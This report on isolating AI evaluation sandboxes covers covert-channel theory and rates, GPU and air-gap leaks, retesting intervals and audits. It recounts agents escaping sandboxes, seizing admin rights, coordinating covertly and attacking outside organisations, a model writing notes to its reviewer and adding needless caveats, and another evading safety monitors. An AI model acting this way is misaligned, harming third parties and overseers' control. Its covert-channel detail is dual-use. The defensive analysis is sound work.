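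Automated tools can also produce many false positives. One reported 117 illegal information flows in a program of about twenty lines, and only one was real. A more careful method that considered what the code meant took two programmer-years to apply by hand to Secure Xenix. An AI model could presumably do much of this work today, but a cloud sandbox has many more parts than a 1980s operating system.

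A stricter approach tries to prove that no channel exists. Let X and Y be two users of a system, and let *w* be any sequence of requests to it that ends with a request from Y. Write *w*/X for the same sequence with all of X's requests deleted, and Y(*w*) for the response that Y gets at the end. X does not interfere with Y if, for every possible *w*,

Y(*w*) = Y(*w*/X)

In other words, Y always sees exactly what it would have seen if X had never done anything. Applied in both directions, this precisely defines what it means for runs to have no contact with each other. OpenAI's package service did not meet this definition because it showed agents one another's downloads. Gligor warns that proving noninterference by hand may be impractical for a large system, so noninterference is more useful as a goal than as a routine check.

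### Rating a channel in bits per second

Many channels are part of the normal operation of a system, so Kemmerer advises measuring how many bits per second each can carry before deciding whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. Gligor gives a simple formula for the maximum rate:

B = b / (T_r + T_s + 2T_cs)

T_s is the average time the sender takes to set the shared attribute, T_r is the average time to read it and prepare for the next bit, and T_cs is the time the computer takes to switch from one program to another. The factor b depends on the encoding and is usually 1. The formula assumes that nothing else is running to cause errors or delays.

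On an IBM PS/2 running Secure Xenix, one covert channel signaled each bit by whether a system table was full. Setting a bit took 3.05 milliseconds, reading it took 12.1, and each of the two context switches took 3, so the rate was 1,000 / (12.1 + 3.05 + 6), or about 47 bits per second. A channel that depended on whether a folder was empty reached only 0.57 bits per second on the same machine because it needed much slower operations. A rate measured on one computer can be badly wrong for a newer one.

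The Orange Book considers a rate above 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and a rate below 1 bit per second acceptable in most uses. It also recommends that systems be able, where possible, to record the use of any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second. Gligor's guide summarises the advice as eliminating channels above 0.1 bits per second where possible, slowing the rest to 1 bit per second or less, auditing any that remain above 0.1, and ignoring anything slower.

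How much these rates matter depends on the size of the secret, since the transfer time is the size divided by the rate. At 1 bit per second, which the Orange Book would accept in most uses, a 256-bit encryption key takes 256 seconds to leak, or a little over four minutes. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so even at 1,000 bits per second, ten times the Orange Book's "high" threshold, it would take 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years.

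Gligor makes the same criticism with two cases. In a system that processes 10,000 satellite images, a channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak fewer than 0.2 percent of them in an hour, which Gligor considers negligible. But in a system whose 64-bit keys last for an eight-hour session, a channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes. To prevent a full key from leaking during a session, the limit would have to be about 0.002 bits per second.

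Agents can coordinate using very few bits. The "GO" message that changed one OpenAI agent's decision in July is 16 bits in ordinary text, so a channel of 1 bit per second would deliver it in 16 seconds. A message this short works only if the receiver already knows the plan, but copies of the same model may need less explanation than unrelated agents would. Gligor also treats covert input as a danger, giving the example of a payments program that prints cheques on secret instructions from an untrusted user.

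Another weakness of the thresholds is that they rate each channel separately. Gligor points out that several senders and receivers can work in parallel, so an analysis of individual channels can't give the maximum rate. A thousand pairs of agents, each moving 1 bit per second, would move 1,000 bits per second in total.

Few organisations have to search for covert channels. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's security catalogue that requires an organisation to search for these channels and estimate the maximum data rate of each. The control is in none of the catalogue's default sets, not even the one for high-impact systems, so it applies only to organisations that choose it.

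### Removing, slowing or watching a channel

Removing a covert channel usually means that programs stop sharing a resource. An operator can give each run its own storage, which closes any channel through shared storage. This wastes space, because one run's storage may sit empty while another run fills its own.

An operator can also slow a channel by adding noise or delay. Some of these measures add almost no overhead. For example, numbering programs at random instead of in order nearly closes a channel that could otherwise carry up to 500 bits per second. Timing channels are harder to close. Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that closing them seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University. That now looks too pessimistic for at least some systems. Gligor cites a 1991 experiment that made time readings less precise for programs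 on a VAX computer and slowed the computer by only 5 or 6 percent.

Auditing leaves the channel open and records its use. An auditor may be able to tell from the record that two programs communicated but not what they sent, because the sender can encrypt the message. Gligor considers auditing impractical for some timing channels.

After a repair, Gligor wants testers to run the channel and measure its remaining rate, because an estimate is no longer enough. Aerospace Corporation's *SC-31(3)* has a related requirement to measure selected channels in the system's actual operating environment. A laboratory copy may have different hardware and much less background noise.

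### Shared hardware in the cloud

Private storage doesn't help if two sandboxes run on the same physical machine. *Protecting Cloud-based CIs* (Vateva-Gurova, Manzoor and colleagues) explains that cloud companies put customers with different security needs on shared hardware, and that even a shared memory cache creates a vulnerability. Ristenpart and colleagues drew attention to this in 2009 by showing that a customer of Amazon's cloud could get a virtual machine onto the same physical computer as a chosen target.

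Most of the early work concerned processors and their caches. Recent papers look at graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) measured a channel between two processes that share one Nvidia GPU but may not communicate:

| GPU, oldest first | Peak rate, million bits per second |
|---|---|
| V100 | 20 |
| A100 | 27 |
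| H100 | 44 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the bits were wrong. The H100 rate is 440,000 times the Orange Book's threshold for a "high" rate, and sending a terabyte would take about two days. The rate has risen with each GPU generation, partly because newer GPUs have more units that can signal at once. An operator who measured a channel on old hardware would have to measure it again after an upgrade.

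Dividing a GPU into partitions doesn't fully prevent covert channels. *PAGE404* (2026) describes two between partitions, one using shared hardware counters and the other using a shared piece of driver software. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a timing channel between separate GPUs that share only the host's memory system.

*NVBleed* (2025) found leakage between two virtual machines on Google's cloud whose GPUs were connected by a fast link. A program in one machine could measure traffic patterns that differed consistently depending on which 3D character the other was drawing. This is a side channel rather than a covert one because the leak is unintentional. The same leak should be easier to use when the sender is deliberately transmitting data.

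*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel* cites two defences, STEALTHMEM (2012) and CATalyst, which protect processor caches in the cloud. Neither was designed for the GPU channels above. Gligor describes a more general defence, in which programs with different security levels never use the hardware at the same time. This leaves processors idle whenever the waiting programs are at different levels. The simplest version for an evaluator is to give a sensitive run its own machine and GPU.

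All these attacks depend on sharing hardware with the right partner. *NVBleed*, for example, assumes that the attacker is already on the victim's host. This requirement is an obstacle in a public cloud but may hardly be one in an AI company's own cluster, where thousands of copies of the same model may run side by side.

A hardware channel between two sandboxes provides a route to the internet only if the receiving sandbox has its own connection. Two agents must also discover the channel and stay synchronized on a busy machine. In the incidents disclosed in 2026, agents communicated through files, folder names and public websites, which are much easier to use. Hardware channels matter most to an operator once those easier routes are closed.

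### Crossing an air gap

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and other systems. Researchers have shown many ways to get data across one. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University, probably the most prolific of these researchers, sorts the channels into acoustic, electromagnetic, magnetic, electric, optical and thermal in his slides for a 2018 security conference (Ben-Gurion University, 2018). He assumes that the attacker already controls a computer inside the gap and only needs to get data out.

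The table gives typical results. Most of the rates come from a comparison in *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026), and the video cable result comes from *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The last column gives the countermeasure that each channel's requirements seem to imply.

| Medium and source | Reported rate | Receiver | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal: processor heat (2015) | 1–8 bits per hour | Heat sensor in an adjacent computer | Keep machines apart |
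| Magnetic: processor (2021) | Up to 5 bits/s | Nearby phone | Keep phones out |
| Acoustic: speakers (2018) | 10–166 bits/s | Other speakers or headphones | Remove speakers and headphones |
| Acoustic: internal speaker (2023) | Up to 20 bits/s | Microphone | Remove the internal speaker |
| Electromagnetic: USB data lines (2016) | 160–640 bits/s | Nearby radio receiver | Shield the room; limit USB devices |
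| Electromagnetic: video cable (2025) | Up to 21,600 bits/s | Long-range radio receiver, up to 87.5 metres away | Shield or remove the cable |
| Electric: mains current (2019) | 10 or 1,000 bits/s | Current sensor on the power line | Control access to the wiring |
| Optical: visible state of a USB mouse (2026) | 1 bit/s | Camera or observer with a clear view | Block the view |
| Electric: USB charging (2026) | 0.2–0.25 bits/s | Phone plugged into the computer | Ban charging; log USB power events |

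These rates come from different laboratories under different conditions, so only large differences between them are meaningful. At 1 to 8 bits per hour, sending a 256-bit key would take between 32 hours and 11 days, and sending a terabyte would be impractical. The video cable is much more worrying. It reached 87.5 metres or 21,600 bits per second, though not both at once, and it worked with the monitor switched off. LoRa receivers, which are long-range, low-power radio equipment already in wide use, can pick up the signal, so an attacker may not need to bring any special equipment near the building. Even at the top rate, a terabyte would take almost 12 years.

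Banning microphones would not stop the 2018 acoustic channel, because ordinary speakers or headphones can act as the receiver. *SmartAttack* (2025) proposes a smartwatch as a receiver, so a rule against phones should cover watches too.

*SPECTER* shows how many conditions such an attack can need. The attacker must have administrator rights on a computer that permits USB devices and responds to commands controlling their power. Some combinations of computer and device gave no usable signal. For iPhones, a person had to watch the charging indicator. The radio version worked with the antenna touching the cable. The attack can also cause notifications or make a mouse stop working, so it best suits an unattended computer. Choi and colleagues present it as a way to steal short secrets and recommend that defenders monitor USB power events as well as USB data.

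### What attackers have actually used

The security company ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 malicious frameworks then known to target air-gapped networks, covering 15 years of attacks. Every one used USB drives to carry data across the gap. ESET found no case of actual or suspected covert physical transmission. People had claimed to see such attacks, but nobody had published a peer-reviewed analysis of one.

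Guri's slides describe a well-known USB attack in which someone left an infected drive in the car park of an American military base in the Middle East, and someone else plugged it into a laptop. Its malware spread to classified networks, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it. Attackers have continued to use USB drives since ESET's review. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that a group called GoldenJackal used them against isolated government computers in Europe.

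ESET's review may have missed some attacks, because security companies learn of new malware mainly from products that report back over the internet, which an air-gapped computer can't do. Several of the 17 frameworks ran for years before anyone exposed them. A radio or acoustic attack would leave even less behind than a USB drive does, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence against such attacks than it seems. The review also predates capable AI agents. But an attacker who can get a USB drive in and out has little reason to use a channel that is millions of times slower, and this probably explains most of the pattern.

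ESET therefore recommends that defenders start with the methods attackers are known to use. Operators should disable or remove USB ports where they can, clean every drive before plugging it in, and stop computers from running programs off removable drives.

### Cloud sandboxes and isolated rooms

For a sandbox in the cloud, storage channels in shared services matter most. They need no special hardware or skill, they can be fast, and agents have already used them. Shared processors and GPUs come next, mainly where many copies of a model run on the same machines. Air-gap channels hardly matter, because their receivers would have to be in or near the data centre and most of these channels require control of the physical machine. An agent in a virtual machine doesn't have that control until it escapes, and by then it would usually find a network connection more useful.

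The order is reversed in an isolated room that has no shared services and runs one evaluation at a time. The main risk there is what people carry in and out, above all USB drives, followed by phones and watches. Cables that radiate signals through the wall rank next, and heat ranks last. An agent acting alone would have nobody outside to pick up its signal. Most of the physical channels also carry data only outwards, so the agent couldn't use them to browse the web or operate a distant computer. Physical channels are a more realistic tool for a human spy or an agent with a human accomplice.

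The model normally runs outside the sandbox, but an air-gapped room has to contain it too, so the model itself could be stolen from the room. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. The physical channels in the table would need years or centuries to move that much data, but someone could carry it out on a pocket-sized USB drive.

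## How often to test, and who should do it

For years, rules have required payment companies and banks to test the barriers inside their networks at set intervals. Evaluation sandboxes don't seem to have a comparable rule yet. The older rules are a useful starting point, although AI agents work much faster than the intruders those rules were meant to stop.

### What the older rules require

PCI DSS is the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards. Many of them keep card data on a separate part of the network, which is called segmentation. Version 4.0.1 (2024) requires a business that relies on segmentation to have someone try to break through it at least every 12 months. A service provider, which handles card data for other businesses, must do this every six months. Both must also repeat the test after any change to the segmentation.

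The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Most of these firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Firms that regulators select must also undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. In this test, testers attack the firm's live systems, imitating the attackers most likely to target it. A regulator can ask for these penetration tests more or less often, depending on the firm's risk.

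The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets no interval in SP 800-137 (2011), its guidance on continuous monitoring. It uses "continuous" to mean that an organisation assesses its controls "at a frequency sufficient to support risk-based security decisions", which can differ for each control. A control needs more frequent checks if its settings change often, it protects something important or it has known weaknesses. New information about threats can also justify more frequent checks.

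If tests run at a fixed interval of T days and an opening appears in the sandbox at a random moment, the next test comes T/2 days later on average.

| Rule | Longest interval | Average wait for the next test |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, service providers | 6 months | 3 months |
| PCI DSS, other businesses | 12 months | 6 months |
| DORA, basic tests | 12 months | 6 months |
| DORA, threat-led tests | 3 years | 18 months |

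In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet 46 hours and 50 minutes after the company brought its rebuilt package service online. A yearly test at a random time would have had about a 0.5 percent chance of falling within that period, and a weekly test about 28 percent. According to OpenAI's timeline, the other repairs didn't last much longer. On the fourth day after the rebuild, the service issued access tokens valid for a year to callers who had not logged in. On the eighth day, agents regained administrator rights.

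Under the card standard, rebuilding the service would have counted as a change and required a new test, even before the yearly one was due. The change rule therefore fits a research environment much better than the yearly deadline does.

These averages assume that the next test finds the opening. If each test has a probability q of finding it, the average wait is T(1/q − 1/2). A daily test that finds an opening one time in ten takes 9.5 days on average, whereas a weekly test that finds it nine times in ten takes 4.3 days. Testing more often is therefore a poor substitute for a better test. The formula also assumes that each test has an independent chance of success, but a test that doesn't cover the package service will never find a route through it, however often it runs.

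### Four reasons to test again

Since the summer, AI companies and evaluators have mostly tied their tests to events instead of dates. The table sorts the published positions by the event that should prompt a test.

| Trigger | Published position | What a test at this point can catch |
|---|---|---|
| A new evaluation or run | Anthropic: verify the configuration before every evaluation. Irregular: revalidate before each run | A connection left open by mistake; an invented name that now belongs to someone |
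| A configuration change | Anthropic: automated review of changes to infrastructure code. OpenAI: continuous testing by AI agents | A new opening, including one that several changes create together |
| A new model | Anthropic: the model under test tries to escape first. AISI: it should have revisited its risk judgment sooner | A boundary that held weaker models but won't hold this one |
| A newly disclosed vulnerability | Australian cyber authorities: attackers may have a working exploit within hours | Software that seemed secure when someone last tested it |

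The first two positions could differ considerably in practice because an evaluation can consist of thousands of runs. Anthropic asks for verification before "every evaluation", so a partner could check once and then launch runs for several days. Irregular wants evaluations revalidated "before each run", which would be much more frequent if a run is a single attempt by a model, though it may mean a round of testing for a customer. A single check at the start would miss anything that changes partway through, such as network settings.

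**Each configuration change.** Anthropic uses software to review changes to its infrastructure code before they merge into the code in use. It lists this review among its controls on AI agents working inside the company, but not among its practices for outside evaluators. Anthropic also treats a repair as a reason to test again. After it froze changes to its training environments in April, every repaired environment needed a new certification before another training run could use it.

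Reviewing one change at a time can miss a gap that several changes open together. OpenAI therefore wants to test the isolation properties themselves. It writes that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once", and urges organisations to have their own AI agents keep trying to break them. This approach can catch a gap even if nobody noticed that a change was relevant to security, but only if the agents are good enough to find it.

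OpenAI is also deciding who may approve returning a system to service after an incident. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, a day after the rebuild. Someone with clear authority over that decision could have required an escape test first.

**Isolation should be tested again with each new model.** AISI's judgment about open internet access went out of date even though the sandbox had not changed. AISI now observes that "no organisation's defences remain sufficient indefinitely". iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says* summarises a similar warning from the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, not years.

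It isn't obvious what counts as a new model. The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that required tests only before releases would not have covered it. OpenAI now plans to measure misaligned behaviour in its most capable models wherever they run, including checkpoints (versions saved during training). Isolation tests should probably cover the same range. Running a long escape test on every checkpoint would be impractical, so developers need a threshold for running one, such as a marked rise in hacking ability. But they measure hacking ability inside the same sandbox whose isolation is in doubt, so it is safest to give a new model its first hacking test with no outside connection, then use the result to decide how much more testing the sandbox needs.

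**Each newly disclosed vulnerability.** The companies say least about this trigger. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), malicious actors may use AI to develop exploits within hours and to chain together several less severe vulnerabilities. Operators who retest only when a flaw is rated "critical" could miss such a chain. Agents in a sandbox can also exploit publicly known flaws, as OpenAI's did on 19 July.

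An operator who keeps a list of the software in each sandbox can check whether a new flaw affects it faster than by mounting an attack, and can pause dangerous runs until the flaw is fixed. The list does not protect against zero-days.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an agent tries to escape n times and fails every time. If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, set this chance to 5 percent:

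(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It gives a 95 percent upper limit on the escape rate. After 300 clean attempts, that limit is 1 percent. If the true rate were above 1 percent, a series of 300 attempts would include at least one escape more than 95 percent of the time.

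| Clean attempts | Highest escape rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The table uses the exact formula because 3/n is much too high when there are only a few attempts. The first row describes OpenAI's situation on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Even if those attempts had been independent, three failures would have been consistent with a route that worked more than half the time.

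Even if testing shows that the escape rate is at most 1 percent, an evaluation of 10,000 runs could still have 100 escapes. Irregular gives an upper figure of 1 in 10,000 for its incidents. To rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need about 30,000 clean runs, so a round of a few thousand could easily miss the problem. A direct test of the connection would need far fewer attempts.

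The evaluation can also include many more chances to escape than the test before it. Suppose each agent, and each attempt by a tester, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular way out. The chance of finding it is 3 percent in a test of 300 attempts, but 86 percent in an evaluation with 20,000 agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so a test of ordinary size beforehand could have missed a route that the agents were very likely to find. This is a strong reason to monitor the runs, however good the earlier test was.

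The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. A firewall rule treats the same request the same way every time, so 300 identical connection attempts count as only one. Copies of one model with the same prompt vary more, but they may all overlook the same weakness. The formula is also of little use for agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI's did.

The result also applies only to one combination of model, sandbox, prompt and token budget, because p depends on all four. If any of them changes, the tester has no limit until they test the new combination. In the benchmark by Marchand and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 failed all its attempts at the three hardest tasks. With 15 attempts, the formula would put its success rate at no more than 18 percent, which may have been accurate for GPT-5. But Claude Mythos Preview, with forty times the token budget, succeeded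 87 percent of the time.

Changing the sandbox invalidates the figure for the same reason. One new setting can create an escape route that works every time, and no number of clean attempts on the old configuration can rule that out. The old result still has some value as evidence, since a sandbox that held a strong model will probably hold a weaker one, and some changes don't affect isolation. But these are judgments about the particular case, and the 95 percent guarantee doesn't cover them.

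### Costs and objections

Frequent testing takes time, and deadlines like Irregular's leave little to spare. If a long escape test has to restart whenever someone changes a setting, the evaluation may never begin. Every run should therefore get a quick automatic check, with long attacks reserved for new models and major redesigns.

The pauses after the 2026 incidents give some idea of how much failing to test can disrupt work. AISI couldn't resume most evaluations for about two months. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments as well as its cyber evaluations. The training pause lasted several weeks, and some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier at the end of August. These figures don't show that routine tests would have taken less time and effort, since the companies haven't published what such tests require. But a few minutes of automatic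 checks before each evaluation would be worthwhile even if they caught very little.

Escape tests are more expensive. Many of the first attempts on the benchmark by Marchand and colleagues cost about a dollar each, so 300 would have cost a few hundred dollars. With forty times as many tokens at the same price per token, 300 attempts would cost about $12,000 and 30,000 attempts about $1.2 million. A large AI company could afford $12,000 for every important model. Spending $1.2 million on every change would be hard to justify, and a small evaluator might not be able to pay that much even once.

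Staffing may limit testing more than money does. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Software flagged the suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and staff couldn't keep up. The April freeze gave Anthropic time to catch up. A company that tests its sandboxes continuously could likewise find possible openings faster than its staff can close them.

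A more worrying objection is that training a model against a monitor may teach it to hide its probing. Anthropic saw a related problem in February while training Mythos Preview. A reward meant to encourage honesty led the model to add excessive caveats to its answers. The model also began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments responsible. This case didn't involve an isolation test, but it shows how a model can learn to satisfy a measure without acquiring the quality being measured.

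Anthropic then deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat or had cheated. In simulated tests afterwards, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Another AI model simulated the results of every command, so the experiment can't show how well the attacks would have worked. But it suggests that faulty training can teach a model to evade monitors even if nobody trains the model against a monitor.

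This is a good reason to keep isolation tests separate from training. A test can't directly teach a model anything if its result never affects the model's reward and its transcripts never enter the training data. It can still influence the model indirectly if a developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes, whatever the reason it passes. Reserving some tests for a final check would reduce this problem. Checks that don't involve the model, such as a script that tries to open a connection, don't carry this risk, so operators can repeat them as often as they like.

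### Dividing the work between developer and evaluator

The people who built a sandbox know best how it works, but they share the assumptions behind it. The financial rules address this by requiring some independence. PCI DSS lets a company's own staff test its segmentation if they are organisationally independent. DORA lets many firms use internal testers for threat-led tests but requires outsiders for every third test, and the most important banks must use outsiders every time.

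In AI evaluation, the developer often owns the model while another company owns the sandbox. Anthropic's practices assign most of the work to the evaluator, who verifies the configuration, supervises the escape test, confirms that the task is solvable and monitors the runs. These practices apply to partners that run cyber evaluations of pre-release models in their own sandboxes, or with their own agents or test software. Anthropic is preparing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

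Anthropic asks these partners to commit to the practices but doesn't say how it would find out if one skipped a check. This omission is significant because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluator contributed to the July incidents, and because the evaluator is working to a deadline that its customer cares about. If the evaluator sent the developer a record of each check before the run started, both companies would at least have the same information.

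OpenAI said in August that it would review its arrangements with outside testers. The review covers how to identify high-risk evaluations, how to judge requests for internet access, and when testers must report an incident. It also covers expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a run. Irregular is expanding its manual review of what models do and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Such a team is more independent than the engineers who build the exercises, but it still works for the company whose sandbox it criticises.

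A more formal division of duties existed before the incidents. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps six kinds of evaluator access against seven security risks, and assigns each protective measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the framework in May with support from Google.

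The framework addresses almost the opposite danger from the one that appeared in July. The risks it covers include theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen credentials and access that lasts too long. These are mostly about what people might do to a model or with it. A sandbox also has to protect outsiders from what the model does by itself. Some of the measures would help with both, especially giving evaluators as few permissions as possible and setting an end date for access. But a developer and an evaluator could divide every duty in the framework between them and still leave nobody responsible for checking that the sandbox is offline.

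### The Australian guidance

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, deals directly with sandboxes. It is for organisations that test the hacking abilities of AI models and agents, or that want to use them in cyber defence. It concentrates on tests with reduced safeguards and tests in which an agent can run code or access tools, credentials or networks. It doesn't cover agents in ordinary use.

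The guidance defines a testing harness as all the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure around a test, which is much broader than the program that runs the agent. Under this definition, OpenAI's harness included its package service and the procedure by which on-call staff decided not to stop the run in June. An organisation that checked only the container would be checking a small part of the harness.

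The guidance lists four key actions:

- **Model the threats.** Organisations should work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. For OpenAI's agents, this would have meant asking what else they could do with permission to write to a package service.
- **Limit permissions and use short-lived credentials.** Operators should be able to revoke credentials quickly. The login that many OpenAI workloads shared, and the tokens valid for a year that the rebuilt service issued, are good examples of what to avoid.
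- **Test emergency shutdown.** Operators must be able to isolate systems or stop a test. OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its runs on 19 July.
- **Fix vulnerabilities and learn from incidents.** Organisations should use what they learn from incidents and evaluations to improve later tests.

These actions match the failures of 2026 well, and the third involves a rehearsal that most of the companies' published plans leave out. But the list doesn't say how often to do any of them. Earlier advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) on AI agents in general doesn't specify an interval either. It recommends "regular" red teaming and security assessments, which a company could reasonably take to mean once a year, and says organisations should give agents more autonomy only as their confidence in them grows.

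The guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests and answer for the risks. That seems the right audience, because several important decisions in 2026 were about what risk to accept: allowing open internet access, restarting tests after a repair, and letting a run continue after an alert. An engineer can report that a sandbox has passed its tests, but someone more senior has to decide whether those tests were good enough for the model about to run.

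### Outside assessors and auditors

So far, outside reviewers have mostly become involved after something went wrong. OpenAI brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings about the July incident, while METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved. Anthropic and AISI both planned reviews with METR. These reviews help establish what happened, but they don't check whether the next sandbox is isolated before an agent runs in it.

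Embedded assessors could do that because they are already inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

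Neither arrangement is primarily a test of sandboxes. METR is best known for measuring what models can do, Apollo for studying whether they scheme, and Goodfire for examining what happens inside them. An assessor with wide access could notice that an evaluation environment was connected to the internet, but might not have the skills or the assignment to attack a package service. If the companies want these assessors to vouch for isolation, they should include isolation testing in the scope of the assessment and add professional penetration testers to the team.

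Government institutes have a different limitation. AISI's job is to test models, not to inspect the sandboxes of the companies that make them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power even to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. They think highly of its record, which includes finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. But an institute that relies on companies' goodwill is in a weak position to insist on seeing their network settings. AISI also runs its own sandboxes, and its July incident shows that evaluators need outside checks as much as developers do.

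The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, may bring in auditors on a larger scale. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be hired before the standards exist. Until the standards are published, it is unclear whether auditors will have to test sandboxes, only review policies about them, or do neither.

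The standards will also need to specify whose sandboxes they cover. Irregular is not one of the six companies, but models from three of them attacked real organisations from environments Irregular had built. An audit limited to the developer's own network would have missed all of those environments.
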